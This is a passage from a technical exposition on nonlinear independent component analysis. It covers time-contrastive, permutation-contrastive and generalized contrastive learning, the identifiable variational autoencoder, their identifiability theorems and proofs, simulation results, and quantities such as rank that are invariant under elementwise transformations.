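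Classification accuracy was above chance but fell as the number of segments grew, because some segments inevitably had similar distributions. Recovery of the sources improved at the same time, so low accuracy is not evidence that TCL has failed.

The second experiment used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records brain activity with sensors around the head, in this case on 306 channels. Nine volunteers had each spent two 10-minute sessions at rest and two 12-minute sessions receiving sounds, images and touches. Hyvärinen and Morioka trained TCL only on the resting sessions, cut into 12.5-second segments, and reduced the data to 10 features. They trained a linear classifier on the features from the other sessions to distinguish the three kinds of stimulus and rest, a task with a chance accuracy of 25%. TCL features gave consistently higher accuracy than those of the three competing methods,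 and networks with three or four layers did better than those with one.

This is evidence that the features are useful, but not that they are the sources, because a brain's true sources are unknown. The experiment also could not have detected a failure of the last step, linear ICA. According to the paper, whitening the features, which only removes their correlations and equalizes their variances, would give the same classification results. All 10 features could therefore have been mixtures of several sources.

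In the reviews published by NIPS (2016), which accepted the paper, one reviewer raised a problem with the training task. When a single output layer had to distinguish segments from all sessions and volunteers, the network mainly learned technical differences between the recordings. Hyvärinen and Morioka avoided this by giving each session its own output layer and sharing the hidden layers. The reviewer thought this relied on prior knowledge, which made the comparison unfair, and added that in financial data the overall size of the market can trivially identify a historical period. Another reviewer asked how to choose the number of segments other than by trial and error. In the MEG experiment, Hyvärinen and Morioka based the segment length on earlier knowledge of how quickly resting brain activity changes.

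### What later methods changed

Hälvä and Hyvärinen (2020), in *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA*, remove the need to choose segments. They point out that a system might switch back and forth between just five states, in which case equal segments would create many unnecessary classes and fail to capture that states recur. Their model assumes an unobserved state that sets the source distributions and changes at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The algorithm alternates between estimating the state at each moment and improving the unmixing network. They prove identifiability if the number of states is known and some further conditions hold. However, the algorithm maximizes the likelihood of the data, which requires the determinant that cancels in TCL, and computing it for a neural network is demanding. *Independent Innovation Analysis for Nonlinear Vector Autoregressive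 Process* (2020) applies both approaches to series in which each observation depends on the previous one and on new independent disturbances, which take the place of the sources. In their 2023 review, Hyvärinen and colleagues describe its use on MEG recordings from 652 people. The features it learned substantially improved the detection of meditation in a separate group of 24.

*Robust contrastive learning and nonlinear ICA in the presence of outliers* (2019) argues that logistic regression, which TCL uses to classify segments, may be sensitive to extreme observations, and proposes more robust versions. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) built data in which the average of one measurement differed greatly between segments. TCL could classify accurately from that measurement alone, without unmixing the data, and it failed to recover the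 sources. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the network reproduces the log density differences exactly. A network can classify segments almost perfectly and still get these differences badly wrong. Their method, iVAE, is a variational autoencoder that also receives the segment label and maximizes a bound on the likelihood. It did not fail on these data, but on ordinary simulated data with five sources and 10 to 50 segments, it was only slightly better than TCL.

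Later work also removed the restriction to a single function q. In *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen describes a 2021 method for time series that assumes no exponential family and allows for measurement noise. Hyvärinen and colleagues changed the training task when they extended the theory from segment labels to other auxiliary variables. Their network learns to distinguish true pairs of observation and auxiliary variable from shuffled pairs.

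## Learning sources by telling true pairs from shuffled pairs

Permutation-contrastive learning (PCL) recovers the sources of a time series by training a neural network to distinguish pairs of consecutive observations from random pairs. *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvarinen and Morioka, 2017) introduced it for sources whose distributions stay the same over time. Time-contrastive learning can't separate such sources, because every segment has the same distribution. PCL instead relies on how each source depends on its own past. "Permutation" refers here to the shuffling of time points, not to the order of the sources, which PCL leaves undetermined, as every other method does.

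A true example pairs the observation x(t) with the previous one, x(t−1). A false example pairs x(t) with x(t*), where t* is a random time. In the street example, a lorry that is audible now was probably audible a tenth of a second ago, so a loud rumble paired with silence is more likely to be a false example. Each observation is equally common in true and false examples, so the network can tell them apart only by learning how consecutive observations are related.

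With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the score that the network assigns to a pair equals the logarithm of a ratio, the density of that pair among true pairs divided by its density among false ones. The stretching terms cancel, as they do in time-contrastive learning. Since the sources are independent of each other, the rest is a sum with one term for each source:

log pᵢ(sᵢ(t), sᵢ(t−1)) − log pᵢ(sᵢ(t)) − log pᵢ(sᵢ(t−1)).

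The network matches this form by computing n features of each observation, comparing each feature only with its own earlier value, and adding up the n results. Whether the features must be the sources depends on how each source relates to its past.

### Conditions on the dependence over time

Write a for the current value of a source, b for its previous value and Q(a, b) for the logarithm of their joint density. If a and b were independent, Q would be a function of a plus a function of b, and its mixed second derivative ∂²Q/∂a∂b would be zero. Hyvarinen and Morioka require "uniform dependency", which means that this derivative differs from zero at almost all pairs of values. They also require that it does not factor as

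∂²Q/∂a∂b = c × α(a) × α(b)

for some function α and constant c. They call a source quasi-Gaussian if it does. Four series with the same coefficient of 0.8 show how the conditions work.

| Source | ∂²Q/∂a∂b | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.8 between consecutive values | 0.8/0.36 ≈ 2.22 | Quasi-Gaussian |
| The exponential of that series | 2.22/(ab) | Quasi-Gaussian |
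| 0.8b plus a disturbance e with density 1/(π cosh e) | 0.8/cosh²(a − 0.8b) | Meets both conditions |
| 0.8b plus a Laplacian disturbance | 0, except where a = 0.8b | Not uniformly dependent |

The exponential of a Gaussian series must be in the same category as the series, because an elementwise transformation turns one into the other and we could not tell from any data which is the source. More generally, if α is never zero, transforming the source by a function whose derivative is α makes the mixed derivative constant, as it is for a Gaussian series.

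PCL cannot separate two Gaussian sources that have the same correlation over time. If the sources have unit variance, the log ratio for a pair of observations depends only on the lengths of the two source vectors and the angle between them. Applying the same rotation to both vectors changes none of these, so a network that computed rotated sources would classify just as well. For Gaussian and similar sources, Hyvärinen and Morioka therefore prove only that PCL undoes the nonlinear part of the mixing. According to the 2019 paper by Hyvärinen and colleagues, PCL separates Gaussian sources under the same conditions as the method of Sprekeler and colleagues, so the sources' autocorrelations must differ. Sufficiently non-Gaussian sources can be separated even if they all have the same distribution.

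The 2017 proof contains an error, which *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* describes as fixable. The proof must show that, for almost every a, a certain function of b is not constant. It shows only that the function cannot be constant for every a, so it could still be constant for some range of a. A source could behave like a Gaussian series when its current value lies in that range and differently elsewhere. Such a source meets the original condition, because no single factorization covers all pairs of values, yet the proof fails for it. The remedy is to rule out the factorization on every open region separately.

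Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021), including Hyvärinen, agree in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* that the original condition was "not quite sufficient". Their theorem requires every source to be uniformly dependent, but on any open region it allows one source to be quasi-Gaussian, much as linear ICA allows one Gaussian source. It recovers the sources up to order and elementwise transformations, and also covers data arranged in space. They give a test for a source that switches between two hidden states, with a different density in each. If both states occur and the next state depends on the current one, the conditions hold exactly when there is no interval on which the two densities are proportional. Suppose that every value between 2 and 3 is twice as likely in one state as in the other. Knowing exactly where a value falls in that range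 then gives no information about the state, and hence none about the next value.

### From past values to any auxiliary variable

Nothing in the training task requires the second member of a pair to be an earlier observation. Generalized contrastive learning, the method of Hyvärinen and colleagues, replaces it with any auxiliary variable u that makes the sources conditionally independent. True examples are pairs (x, u) as observed. For the false examples, one shuffles the values of u among the observations. The network computes the regression function

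r(x, u) = ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + ... + ψₙ(hₙ(x), u)

and assigns the pair a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−r)) of being true. Each term uses a single feature hᵢ(x) together with u, and the functions ψᵢ are learned along with the features. With unlimited data, r(x, u) becomes log p(x | u) − log p(x). If a certain rumble is three times as common at eight in the morning as over the whole day, the network gives that rumble paired with eight o'clock a probability of 3/4.

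Theorem 1 of the paper makes five assumptions:

1. The data follow the model x = f(s), where f and its inverse are smooth and the sources are independent given u.
2. The log density qᵢ(sᵢ, u) of each source given u is smooth in sᵢ.
3. The variability assumption holds.
4. The network can approximate any hᵢ and ψᵢ.
5. The function h = (h₁, ..., hₙ) is invertible, and both h and its inverse are smooth.

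In the limit of infinite data, the features are then the sources, up to order and a separate invertible transformation of each.

Hyvärinen and colleagues consider the variability assumption the only statistical condition that is not weak or natural. It requires that, at every s, there are 2n + 1 values of u, each giving a vector of the derivatives qᵢ′ and qᵢ″, such that subtracting the first vector from the other 2n leaves linearly independent vectors. With a single source, this means that the points (q′, q″) for the three values of u must not lie on one line.

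If u is the previous value of the third source in the table, then at s = 0 the values u = 0, 1 and −1 give the points (0, −1), (0.66, −0.56) and (−0.66, −0.56), which form a triangle. For the Gaussian source, q″ doesn't depend on the previous value, so all the points lie on one line and the assumption fails. With n sources like the third one, we can start from any set of previous values and change each source's previous value in two ways while keeping the others fixed. The starting set and the 2n changed sets are the required 2n + 1 values.

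The assumption requires more than a large effect of u. With five sources, u must take at least 11 values, and the source distributions must differ across those values in shape as well as in a single adjustable strength. If u acts on each source through only one sufficient statistic, the assumption can't hold, and the recovered sources may still be linearly mixed, which linear ICA would then have to undo.

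### The proof

The proof compares the learned coordinates y = h(x) with the true sources s. Because h is invertible, we can recover x from y and then s from x, which gives a map v with s = v(y). The aim is to show that each vᵢ depends on only one entry of y.

The trained regression function equals log p(x | u) − log p(x), and the stretching terms cancel again. In the coordinates y, the equation for two sources is

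ψ₁(y₁, u) + ψ₂(y₂, u) = q₁(v₁(y), u) + q₂(v₂(y), u) − log p(v(y)),

where p(s) is the density of the sources when u is ignored.

Now differentiate both sides once with respect to y₁ and once with respect to y₂. On the left, each term contains only one of the two coordinates, so the result is zero. Writing ∂₁ and ∂₂ for the two derivatives, the chain rule gives

q₁″ × (∂₁v₁)(∂₂v₁) + q₂″ × (∂₁v₂)(∂₂v₂) + q₁′ × ∂₁∂₂v₁ + q₂′ × ∂₁∂₂v₂ = c(y),

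where c(y) is the mixed derivative of log p(v(y)). The four derivatives of the log densities change with u. The four expressions that multiply them do not, because v converts one set of coordinates into another without reference to u. Nor does c(y).

Fix y and write down this equation for the five values of u that the variability assumption provides. Subtracting the first equation from the other four removes c(y) and leaves four linear equations in four unknowns, with zeros on the right. The coefficients are the entries of the four difference vectors, which are linearly independent, so all four unknowns must be zero. In particular,

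(∂₁v₁)(∂₂v₁) = 0 and (∂₁v₂)(∂₂v₂) = 0.

At each point, then, each true source changes with at most one learned coordinate. Because v has a smooth inverse, each source must change with exactly one, and the two sources must change with different ones. The pairing is the same in every region, by the earlier continuity argument. For n sources, each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of coordinates gives an equation of the same kind with 2n unknowns, which is where the number 2n + 1 comes from.

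The total and the share, the false sources from the example with two waiting times, show the equation at work. Let y₁ be the total and y₂ the share, so that s₁ = y₁(1 − y₂) and s₂ = y₁y₂. The mixed derivatives ∂₁∂₂v₁ and ∂₁∂₂v₂ are −1 and 1. If the waiting times have rates λ₁(u) and λ₂(u), the reciprocals of their means, then qᵢ′ = −λᵢ(u) and qᵢ″ = 0. The equation becomes

λ₁(u) − λ₂(u) = c(y) for every u.

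The false sources are therefore rejected unless the difference between the rates stays constant, which is why they were rejected when only one mean halved but not when both did. Exponential waiting times don't satisfy the variability assumption, because the second derivatives of their log-densities are always zero. So the assumption isn't necessary for rejecting these false sources, but it is enough to reject all false sources that mix the true ones.

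The proof shows only that each source is a function of one coordinate, sᵢ = vᵢ(yⱼ). It does not determine the shape of vᵢ. Differentiating with respect to two different coordinates makes the left side zero, but differentiating twice with respect to y₁ leaves ψ₁″(y₁, u). Because ψ₁ can take whatever form satisfies the resulting equation, that equation does not restrict v₁. If we replaced y₁ by y₁ + y₁³, the network could undo the change inside ψ₁ and classify exactly as well as before.

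The same calculation applies without a classifier to two models with the same data distribution. The log densities of the second model's sources replace ψ₁ and ψ₂, and the stretching term log |det Jv(y)|, where Jv is the matrix of derivatives of v, replaces −log p(v(y)). The stretching term doesn't contain u, so it also cancels in the subtraction. Any map between the two models' sources is therefore a reordering combined with an elementwise transformation. The data can't exclude any smooth map of this form, so the sources are determined up to exactly these maps.

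### What the network must be able to do

The proof uses the invertibility of h to define v. Invertibility also rules out features that discard information, such as the magnitudes |s| that time-contrastive learning recovers from Laplacian sources. The network has to keep the sign in h and take the absolute value inside ψ.

An ordinary neural network isn't guaranteed to be invertible. Hyvärinen and colleagues hope that only the rigorous theory needs the invertibility constraint, and they report that networks trained without it usually seem to be invertible anyway. PCL didn't impose the constraint, but Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest that uniform dependency, which their own theorem does not require, has a somewhat similar effect in PCL.

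The theorem also implicitly requires log p(s) to be a sum of functions of single sources. This fails when the sources are dependent once u is ignored, which the paper allows. For example, traffic and birdsong may be independent within each hour but both louder in the morning. The target log p(x | u) − log p(x) contains log p(s), while the regression function is a sum of terms with one feature each. If the variability assumption holds, no choice of ψ and h can then reach the target. If one did, the proof would make the features equivalent to the sources, and log p(s) would have to split into single-source terms. Adding a free function a(x) to r(x, u) fixes this. Because a(x) does not depend on u, it cancels in the same subtraction as log p(s), and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Hyvärinen and colleagues include such a term in their separate theorem for exponential families. The comparison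 of two models above doesn't need this term, so the problem limits the training method but not identifiability.

### Choosing the auxiliary variable

With u = x(t−1), the method is essentially PCL. With u = t, it handles sources whose distributions drift, without requiring the user to divide the recording into segments, although Hyvärinen and colleagues found segments very useful computationally. Unlike time-contrastive learning, the method leaves neither a linear mixture nor a lost sign under the conditions of Theorem 1, which require an invertible h and exclude the simplest source distributions.

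The variable u can also combine history and time, u = (x(t−1), t), to use both drift and dependence on the past. Hyvärinen and colleagues advise shuffling the two together, with one random time t* for both, because they expect this to give u a stronger effect on the sources. For images, u could be the position of a pixel or patch, or an accompanying sound or text. In a brain-imaging experiment, it could describe the stimulus.

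A class label also works. Hyvärinen and colleagues argue that finding sources in labelled data is useful because scientists often care more about the structure of the data than about predicting the label, which may only record the treatment a patient received. Theorem 1 needs at least 2n + 1 distinct labels for n sources, so a trial with one treatment group and one control group has too few labels for even a single source, which needs three.

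*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) studies how to recover sources from two measurements of them, the second possibly corrupted. If the original and corrupted sources are uniformly dependent, treating them as consecutive values of a time series makes the problem theoretically equivalent to the one PCL solves. The two measurements may come from different mixing functions and need not be simultaneous, whereas PCL assumes that one mixing function applies at all times.

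Computing u from x itself requires no extra data, but it usually destroys conditional independence. Suppose we label each moment in the street "loud" or "quiet" according to the microphones. Among the loud moments, those with little traffic must have a lot of birdsong, so the two sources become dependent given the label even if they were independent before. Hyvärinen and colleagues use the extreme case x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and u = x₁. Once u is known, one source determines the other, since s₁ = u − s₂. They add that if such a u could make the sources identifiable, it would contradict Darmois's result, because u contains no information beyond what is in x. The previous observation x(t−1) avoids this objection, since it is not a function of x(t).

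### The simulations of 2019

Hyvärinen and colleagues tested the method on five simulated sources with 65,536 (2¹⁶) data points on a two-dimensional grid. Each source was a Laplacian scale mixture, made by drawing a standardized Laplacian number at every grid point and multiplying it by a scale that varied over the grid. They built the scales from Gaussian bumps at random locations, which created patches of higher variance. A random three-layer network mixed the sources, and the position on the grid served as u. The network for h also had three layers and took absolute values in the last one. They did not constrain it to be invertible. After training, they applied linear ICA to the features, but also reported results for the raw features.

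In another simulation, the sources were time series with 10, 50, 100 or 300 segments. Each source had a separate random variance in every segment, and u was the segment's index. In both cases, the method performed about as well as time-contrastive learning. Hyvärinen and colleagues wanted only to confirm that the general framework includes something similar to time-contrastive learning, not to beat it.

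The paper presents the grid experiment as a test of the case in Theorem 1, but it probably isn't one. Once the scales are fixed, the log density of a source at a given grid point is a constant minus √2|s|/σ(u), where σ(u) is the scale there. Its second derivative in s is zero wherever s ≠ 0, at every grid point, so the variability assumption fails however many points there are. By the paper's definition, u affects such a source through the single statistic |s|. The experiment is evidence that contrastive learning can work on sources of this simpler type, for which linear ICA is the appropriate last step, but it doesn't show how well the method works when Theorem 1 applies.

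Before scoring, Hyvärinen and colleagues found the best one-to-one matching between recovered coordinates and true sources and flipped signs where necessary. They then computed the Pearson correlation, which doesn't depend on scale or offset. For the segmented series they correlated absolute values, because the method didn't determine the sign of each sample. They don't mention absolute values for the grid experiment, where the same problem should arise. The classification task again didn't require preserving the signs, and the magnitude of a symmetric source has zero correlation with the source itself.

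Matching and flipping remove the unknown order and orientation from the score, but not the unknown increasing function. If a method recovers s + s³ from a Laplacian source s with density ½e^(−|s|), the result is a complete success under Theorem 1, yet its correlation with s is only about 0.66. A correlation near 1 would show more than the theorem guarantees, because the recovered coordinate would then be close to a linear function of the source.

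## Source distributions that are too simple, and the linear mixture they leave

The variability assumption fails whenever the auxiliary variable u acts on each source through a single adjustable strength. Contrastive learning then recovers only linear mixtures of functions of the sources. This exception includes Laplacian and Gaussian sources whose variance changes over time, the usual choice in simulations.

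### The order of a source

In their 2019 paper on contrastive learning, Hyvärinen and colleagues call a source conditionally exponential of order k if its density has the form

p(s | u) = Q(s)/Z(u) × exp[λ₁(u) T₁(s) + ... + λₖ(u) Tₖ(s)].

The sufficient statistics T₁, ..., Tₖ are fixed functions of the source, and none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The weights λ₁, ..., λₖ change with u, the baseline Q is the same for every u, and Z makes the density integrate to one.

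A Gaussian source with a changing mean and a constant variance has order one, with T(s) = s. If the mean stays at zero and the variance changes, the order is still one, but T(s) = s². If both change, the order is two, with statistics s and s². A Gaussian time series has order one when u is its past, because the past affects only the mean of the next value.

Measuring the source on another scale changes the statistics and the baseline but not the number of terms, so the order stays the same.

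Theorem 2 of the paper says that the variability assumption cannot hold for sources of order one. The assumption compares the first two derivatives of each source's log density at different values of u. For a source of order one, subtracting the derivatives at a reference value u₀ leaves

[λ(u) − λ(u₀)] × (T′(s), T″(s)).

Changing u can change this vector's length or reverse it, but keeps it on the same line. If T(s) = s² and s = 1, for example, every difference is a multiple of (2, 2). Each source supplies one direction, so n sources supply only n, however many values u takes, but the assumption requires 2n linearly independent vectors.

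For higher orders, the theorem's sufficient condition is that, at almost every value of s, the pairs (T′, T″) of a source's different statistics are not all proportional to each other. If the weights are then drawn independently at random from a continuous range, the variability assumption holds with probability one. The earlier example of waiting times and their sums, with statistics s and ln s, meets this condition.

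Gaussian sources whose mean and variance both change meet the condition, because the first and second derivatives of s and s², (1, 0) and (2s, 2), are not proportional. Hyvärinen and colleagues say that the condition excludes these sources, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

### What contrastive learning recovers

Theorem 3 of the same paper covers conditionally exponential sources of any order k. It requires nk + 1 values of u at which the weights, after subtracting their values at u₀, form an invertible matrix of size nk by nk. The network computes nk features h(x) and gives each pair the score

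r(x, u) = h(x) · v(u) + a(x) + b(u),

where v, a and b are also learned. With unlimited data, the features satisfy

T(s) = A h(x) − c.

Here T(s) lists all nk statistics of the sources, A is an unknown matrix and c is an unknown vector. For two sources with changing variances, the features might be s₁² + s₂² and 3s₁² − s₂². The theorem does not require h to be invertible, so the features may also lose the signs of the sources, as in this example.

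Time-contrastive learning leaves the same kind of mixture. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that its theory never showed whether the mixture came from the model, in which case no method could remove it, or only from the algorithm. Their own theorem does not settle this, because it describes the output of one training method. Whether the mixture comes from the model or the algorithm turned out to depend on the statistic.

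### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem and colleagues answered most of the question with the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE). Its decoder maps sources to observations, and its encoder estimates the sources from an observation. An ordinary variational autoencoder assumes the same source distribution, called the prior, for every observation. In iVAE, the prior is a product of conditionally exponential densities whose weights depend on u through a lookup table or a second neural network. The mixing function only has to be one-to-one, so there can be more measurements than sources. The model also allows additive noise.

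The likelihood p(x | u) is hard to compute because it averages over all the source values that might have produced x. Training therefore maximizes a lower bound on log p(x | u),

E[log p(x, s | u) − log q(s | x, u)],

where q(s | x, u) is the encoder's distribution for the sources and E averages over samples from it. In the experiments, the encoder computes a mean and a variance for each source, the program draws a sample, and the decoder tries to reproduce x from that sample. The bound rises when the reconstruction improves, and falls when the encoder's distribution moves away from the prior for that value of u.

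The gap between the bound and the log-likelihood is the mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between q and the exact distribution of the sources given x and u. If the encoder can represent that distribution and training finds the maximum, the model learned from unlimited data is the true one, up to the transformations the identifiability theorems leave open. When the mixing is nonlinear, the Gaussian encoder in the experiments can generally only approximate the exact distribution.

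Three theorems describe what remains undetermined. All require nk + 1 suitable values of u, as in the contrastive theorem, and a mild condition on the noise.

| Theorem | Order | Sufficient statistics | Mixing function | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Differentiable almost everywhere, and linearly independent on every set of positive measure | One-to-one | An invertible linear mixture of all nk statistics, plus constants |
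| 2 | Two or more | Also twice differentiable | Also has all mixed second derivatives | Reordering and elementwise transformations |
| 3 | One | Also not monotonic | Also has continuous partial derivatives | Reordering and elementwise transformations |

For Theorem 1, take two models that give x the same distribution at every u. Call the sources s and their statistics T in one model, and y and S in the other. Subtracting log densities, as in time-contrastive learning, leaves nk linear equations, and solving them gives

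T(s) = A S(y) + c,

with an invertible matrix A. As Xi and Bloem-Reddy observed, this result follows from the exponential-family prior alone. The argument needs neither independent sources nor a smooth mixing function.

Suppose that two dependent sources, s₁ and s₂, are jointly Gaussian at each u, and that their means, variances and correlation may all change with u. Their statistics are s₁, s₂, s₁², s₂² and s₁s₂. If the second model has the same form, six suitable values of u are enough to show that y₁ and y₁² are both polynomials of degree at most two in s₁ and s₂. Hence y₁ has degree one, because otherwise its square would have degree four, and the same holds for y₂. The prior alone therefore removes the nonlinear part of the mixing. But every invertible linear mixture of s₁ and s₂ is also jointly Gaussian, so ruling out any of these mixtures requires a further assumption, such as independence.

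### From a linear mixture to separate sources

Theorem 2 uses independence by having each statistic depend on only one source. Differentiating the equation above with respect to two different sources therefore gives zero on the left. On the right, each coordinate of y contributes at least two statistics whose pairs of derivatives are not proportional. As in the proof for contrastive learning, this makes the product of any coordinate's derivatives with respect to two different sources zero. Each yⱼ then depends on one source, and A only matches the k statistics of one source with the k statistics of one coordinate.

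With one statistic per source, this counting argument fails, but Comon's theorem on linear ICA can replace it. When u is fixed, the variables T₁(s₁), ..., Tₙ(sₙ) are independent, as are S₁(y₁), ..., Sₙ(yₙ), and an invertible matrix converts one set into the other. By Comon's theorem, this matrix can only reorder and rescale the variables, unless at least two of the Tᵢ(sᵢ) are Gaussian. The argument needs the statistics to be independent only at a fixed u, whereas the last step of time-contrastive learning needs them to be independent over the whole data set. Running linear ICA on the features from a single long segment could avoid that requirement.

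Khemakhem and colleagues prove Theorem 3 by a different route, which uses the shape of the statistics. Suppose both models have two sources and the statistic s². Theorem 1 then gives

s₁² = a y₁² + b y₂² + c

for some constants a, b and c. The left side reaches its minimum wherever s₁ = 0. In the plane of y₁ and y₂ these points form a whole curve, because the map between the two models is smooth and invertible. If a and b were both positive, the right side would reach its minimum only at the single point y₁ = y₂ = 0. If either were negative, it would have no minimum. One of them must therefore be zero, so s₁ depends on only one coordinate.

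In their 2023 review, Hyvärinen and colleagues write that in the simplest models only the squares of the sources can be recovered. This holds for the features that a classifier learns, but in iVAE the recovered coordinate is y₁ itself. If the decoder is smooth and one-to-one, y₁ must either always increase or always decrease as its source increases. The mixture and the lost signs are therefore shortcomings of the classification methods when the statistic is s², not of the model.

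### Gaussian sources

The mixture does belong to the model if u changes only the means of Gaussian sources. Let two sources have variance 1 and the means (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) at three values of u, which satisfies Theorem 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and y₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

At every u, the rotated sources are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. Their means are (0, 0), (1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, 1.41). They satisfy every assumption that the original sources do, and a matching rotation in the decoder leaves the data unchanged. Khemakhem and colleagues prove the general result as Proposition 1. More values of u don't remove this ambiguity, because the second model can always use the rotated means.

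In the street example, suppose the levels of traffic and birdsong in decibels were Gaussian, with averages that change by the hour and constant variances. Then no number of hours of recording would be enough to separate them. Measuring sound power instead would not help, because power is an exponential function of the decibel level and the order of a source does not depend on the scale used to measure it.

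Proposition 1 also lists exponential sources as an exception, which appears to be a mistake. Its proof assumes that a rotation leaves the baseline unchanged, but exponential variables cannot be negative, and a 45-degree rotation moves the region where both are positive. Independent exponential variables are also not Gaussian, so Comon's theorem rules out a remaining mixture. For sources of order one, the theorem allows a mixture to survive only if at least two of them have a statistic T(s) that is Gaussian at every u. In that case, u shifts the mean of T(s) but not its variance, because multiplying a Gaussian density by e^(λT) leaves the variance unchanged.

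Changing only the variances gives the opposite result. If both means stay at zero and the variances are (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) at the three values of u, the covariance of the rotated sources is half the difference between the variances, which is 0, −1.5 and 1.5. The rotated sources are dependent at two of the three values, so an analyst would reject them. Theorem 3 also rules out every other map that mixes the sources, including nonlinear ones. The two variances must change in different ways, because if they were equal at every u, the rotated sources would always be independent.

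If both means and variances change, the order is two and Theorem 2 applies. Two sources then need five suitable values of u instead of three, and they are again determined up to reordering and elementwise transformations.

Even less is left undetermined if the fitted prior is also Gaussian, as Khemakhem and colleagues assume in practice. The statistics s and s² must then both be combinations of y, y² and a constant. If s contained a term in y², its square would contain a term in y⁴, so s must be a straight-line function of y. But we cannot tell from the data whether the sources are Gaussian. If the true sources were exponentials of Gaussian variables, the same model would fit perfectly and return their logarithms.

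### Recovery experiments

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on simulated Gaussian sources with 40 segments of 1,000 points each. The sources had zero means and variances drawn at random between 0.5 and 3 for every segment. A four-layer network mixed them. With five sources and five measurements, iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement did not recover the sources, and iVAE's advantage over them grew with the number of sources.

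This is a closer match than Theorem 3 guarantees. But the simulated sources were Gaussian, so a Gaussian prior would reduce the remaining elementwise function to a straight line. The score is therefore little evidence of how well iVAE recovers sources whose distributions differ from its prior.

In a smaller example, two Gaussian sources had means and variances that changed across five segments, the minimum number required by Theorem 2. The paper describes the recovery as correct up to "rotation and sign flip". The theorem allows only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, which swap the sources or change their signs.

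The training objective can also help a user choose the number of latent variables and the network settings when the sources are unknown. In a simulation with 80 measurements and 15 sources, the bound improved more slowly once the model had about 15 latent variables. Across different network settings, a higher bound was associated with more accurate recovery. But if the sources are Gaussian and only their means change, a user cannot detect a wrong rotation from the likelihood, because every rotation gives the same value.

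The real-data test used brain scans of one man on 84 days, with 518 measurements a day from six regions in and around the hippocampus. The day served as u, and the recovered sources helped infer which regions influence which. Both of the anatomically impossible connections found with iVAE could be explained as indirect effects, but those found with time-contrastive learning could not. Nobody knows the true sources, so this test can check only whether the results are plausible. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew the published paper's claim that the theory covers discrete observations after they found an error in the proof. Their simulations with discrete data still suggest that recovery may be possible.

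Researchers still use iVAE as a comparison method, for example in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026). Chang and Kim (2026) report a less favourable result for iVAE in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics*, which proposes a competing model for time series. They simulated five sources and 20 measurements at 200 time points and repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds.

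| Simulated data | iVAE, MCC | Ordinary variational autoencoder, MCC | Chang and Kim's model, MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources that depend on their past | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Sources without such dependence | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The auxiliary variable gave iVAE no clear advantage in either case. The differences in the second row are within about one standard deviation across seeds. The data sets had 200 points, compared with 40,000 in the original simulations. These results don't contradict the theorems, which assume unlimited data, but they show that an identifiable model may do no better than an unidentifiable one on a small sample.

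*Identifiable Bayesian Deep Generative Copulas with Unknown Layer Widths* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that iVAE's network weights showed no meaningful structure on data from a personality survey. The iVAE model had only one latent variable, so the result can't show whether iVAE separates sources.

All the MCC scores above are poor at detecting linear mixtures. Suppose two sources have unit variance. If they are uncorrelated and each recovered coordinate is one source plus a third of the other, the MCC is still 0.95. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that correlation between the sources makes this worse, because it raises the MCC of a fixed linear mixture. For the coordinates s₁ + 0.5s₂ and 0.5s₁ + s₂, the MCC is 0.89 if the sources are uncorrelated and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.8. Traffic and birdsong that both become louder in the morning could easily be this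 correlated. In a simulation, regressing each coordinate on all the true sources would expose the mixture, since the coefficients here are 1 and 0.5 at either correlation.

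## Order, events and statistical dependence that survive any elementwise transformation

A recovered coordinate orders observations by how much of a source they have, though possibly in reverse, and shows how closely the source is related to other variables. It does not determine the source's average, variance or zero point. An invariant is a quantity whose value stays the same under every transformation in the remaining class.

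If the possible values of a source s fill an interval, every recovered version has the form t = h(s), where h is continuous and invertible, with inverse g, and therefore either rises throughout or falls throughout. In the street example, suppose the traffic level s is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at five moments, the method returns t = exp(−s), and v is a camera's count of the pedestrians.

| Moment | s | t = exp(−s) | Rank by s | Rank by t | v |
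|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.135 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 0.050 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 0.018 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

### Order and events

The most basic invariant is betweenness. If a < b < c, then h(a) < h(b) < h(c) for an increasing h and h(a) > h(b) > h(c) for a decreasing one. Either way, h(b) lies between the other two, as C lies between B and D on both scales. Betweenness captures everything the data determine about order. Once someone decides that E has more traffic than A, betweenness determines every other comparison. *On omega-categorical structures with few finite substructures* (2018) gives the equivalent result for the rational numbers, that the invertible maps that preserve betweenness are those that preserve the order and those that reverse it.

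Among m observations without ties, an increasing h leaves each rank r unchanged. A decreasing h changes it to m + 1 − r, a step that *Geometric Stability* (2026) uses for ranked distances. If m is odd, reversal maps the middle rank, (m + 1)/2, to itself, so the median observation, here C, is the same on every scale. If m is even, the same two observations stay in the middle, but the point halfway between them depends on the scale. For A to D, the halfway point is 1.5 in s and 0.252 in t, which corresponds to s = 1.38.

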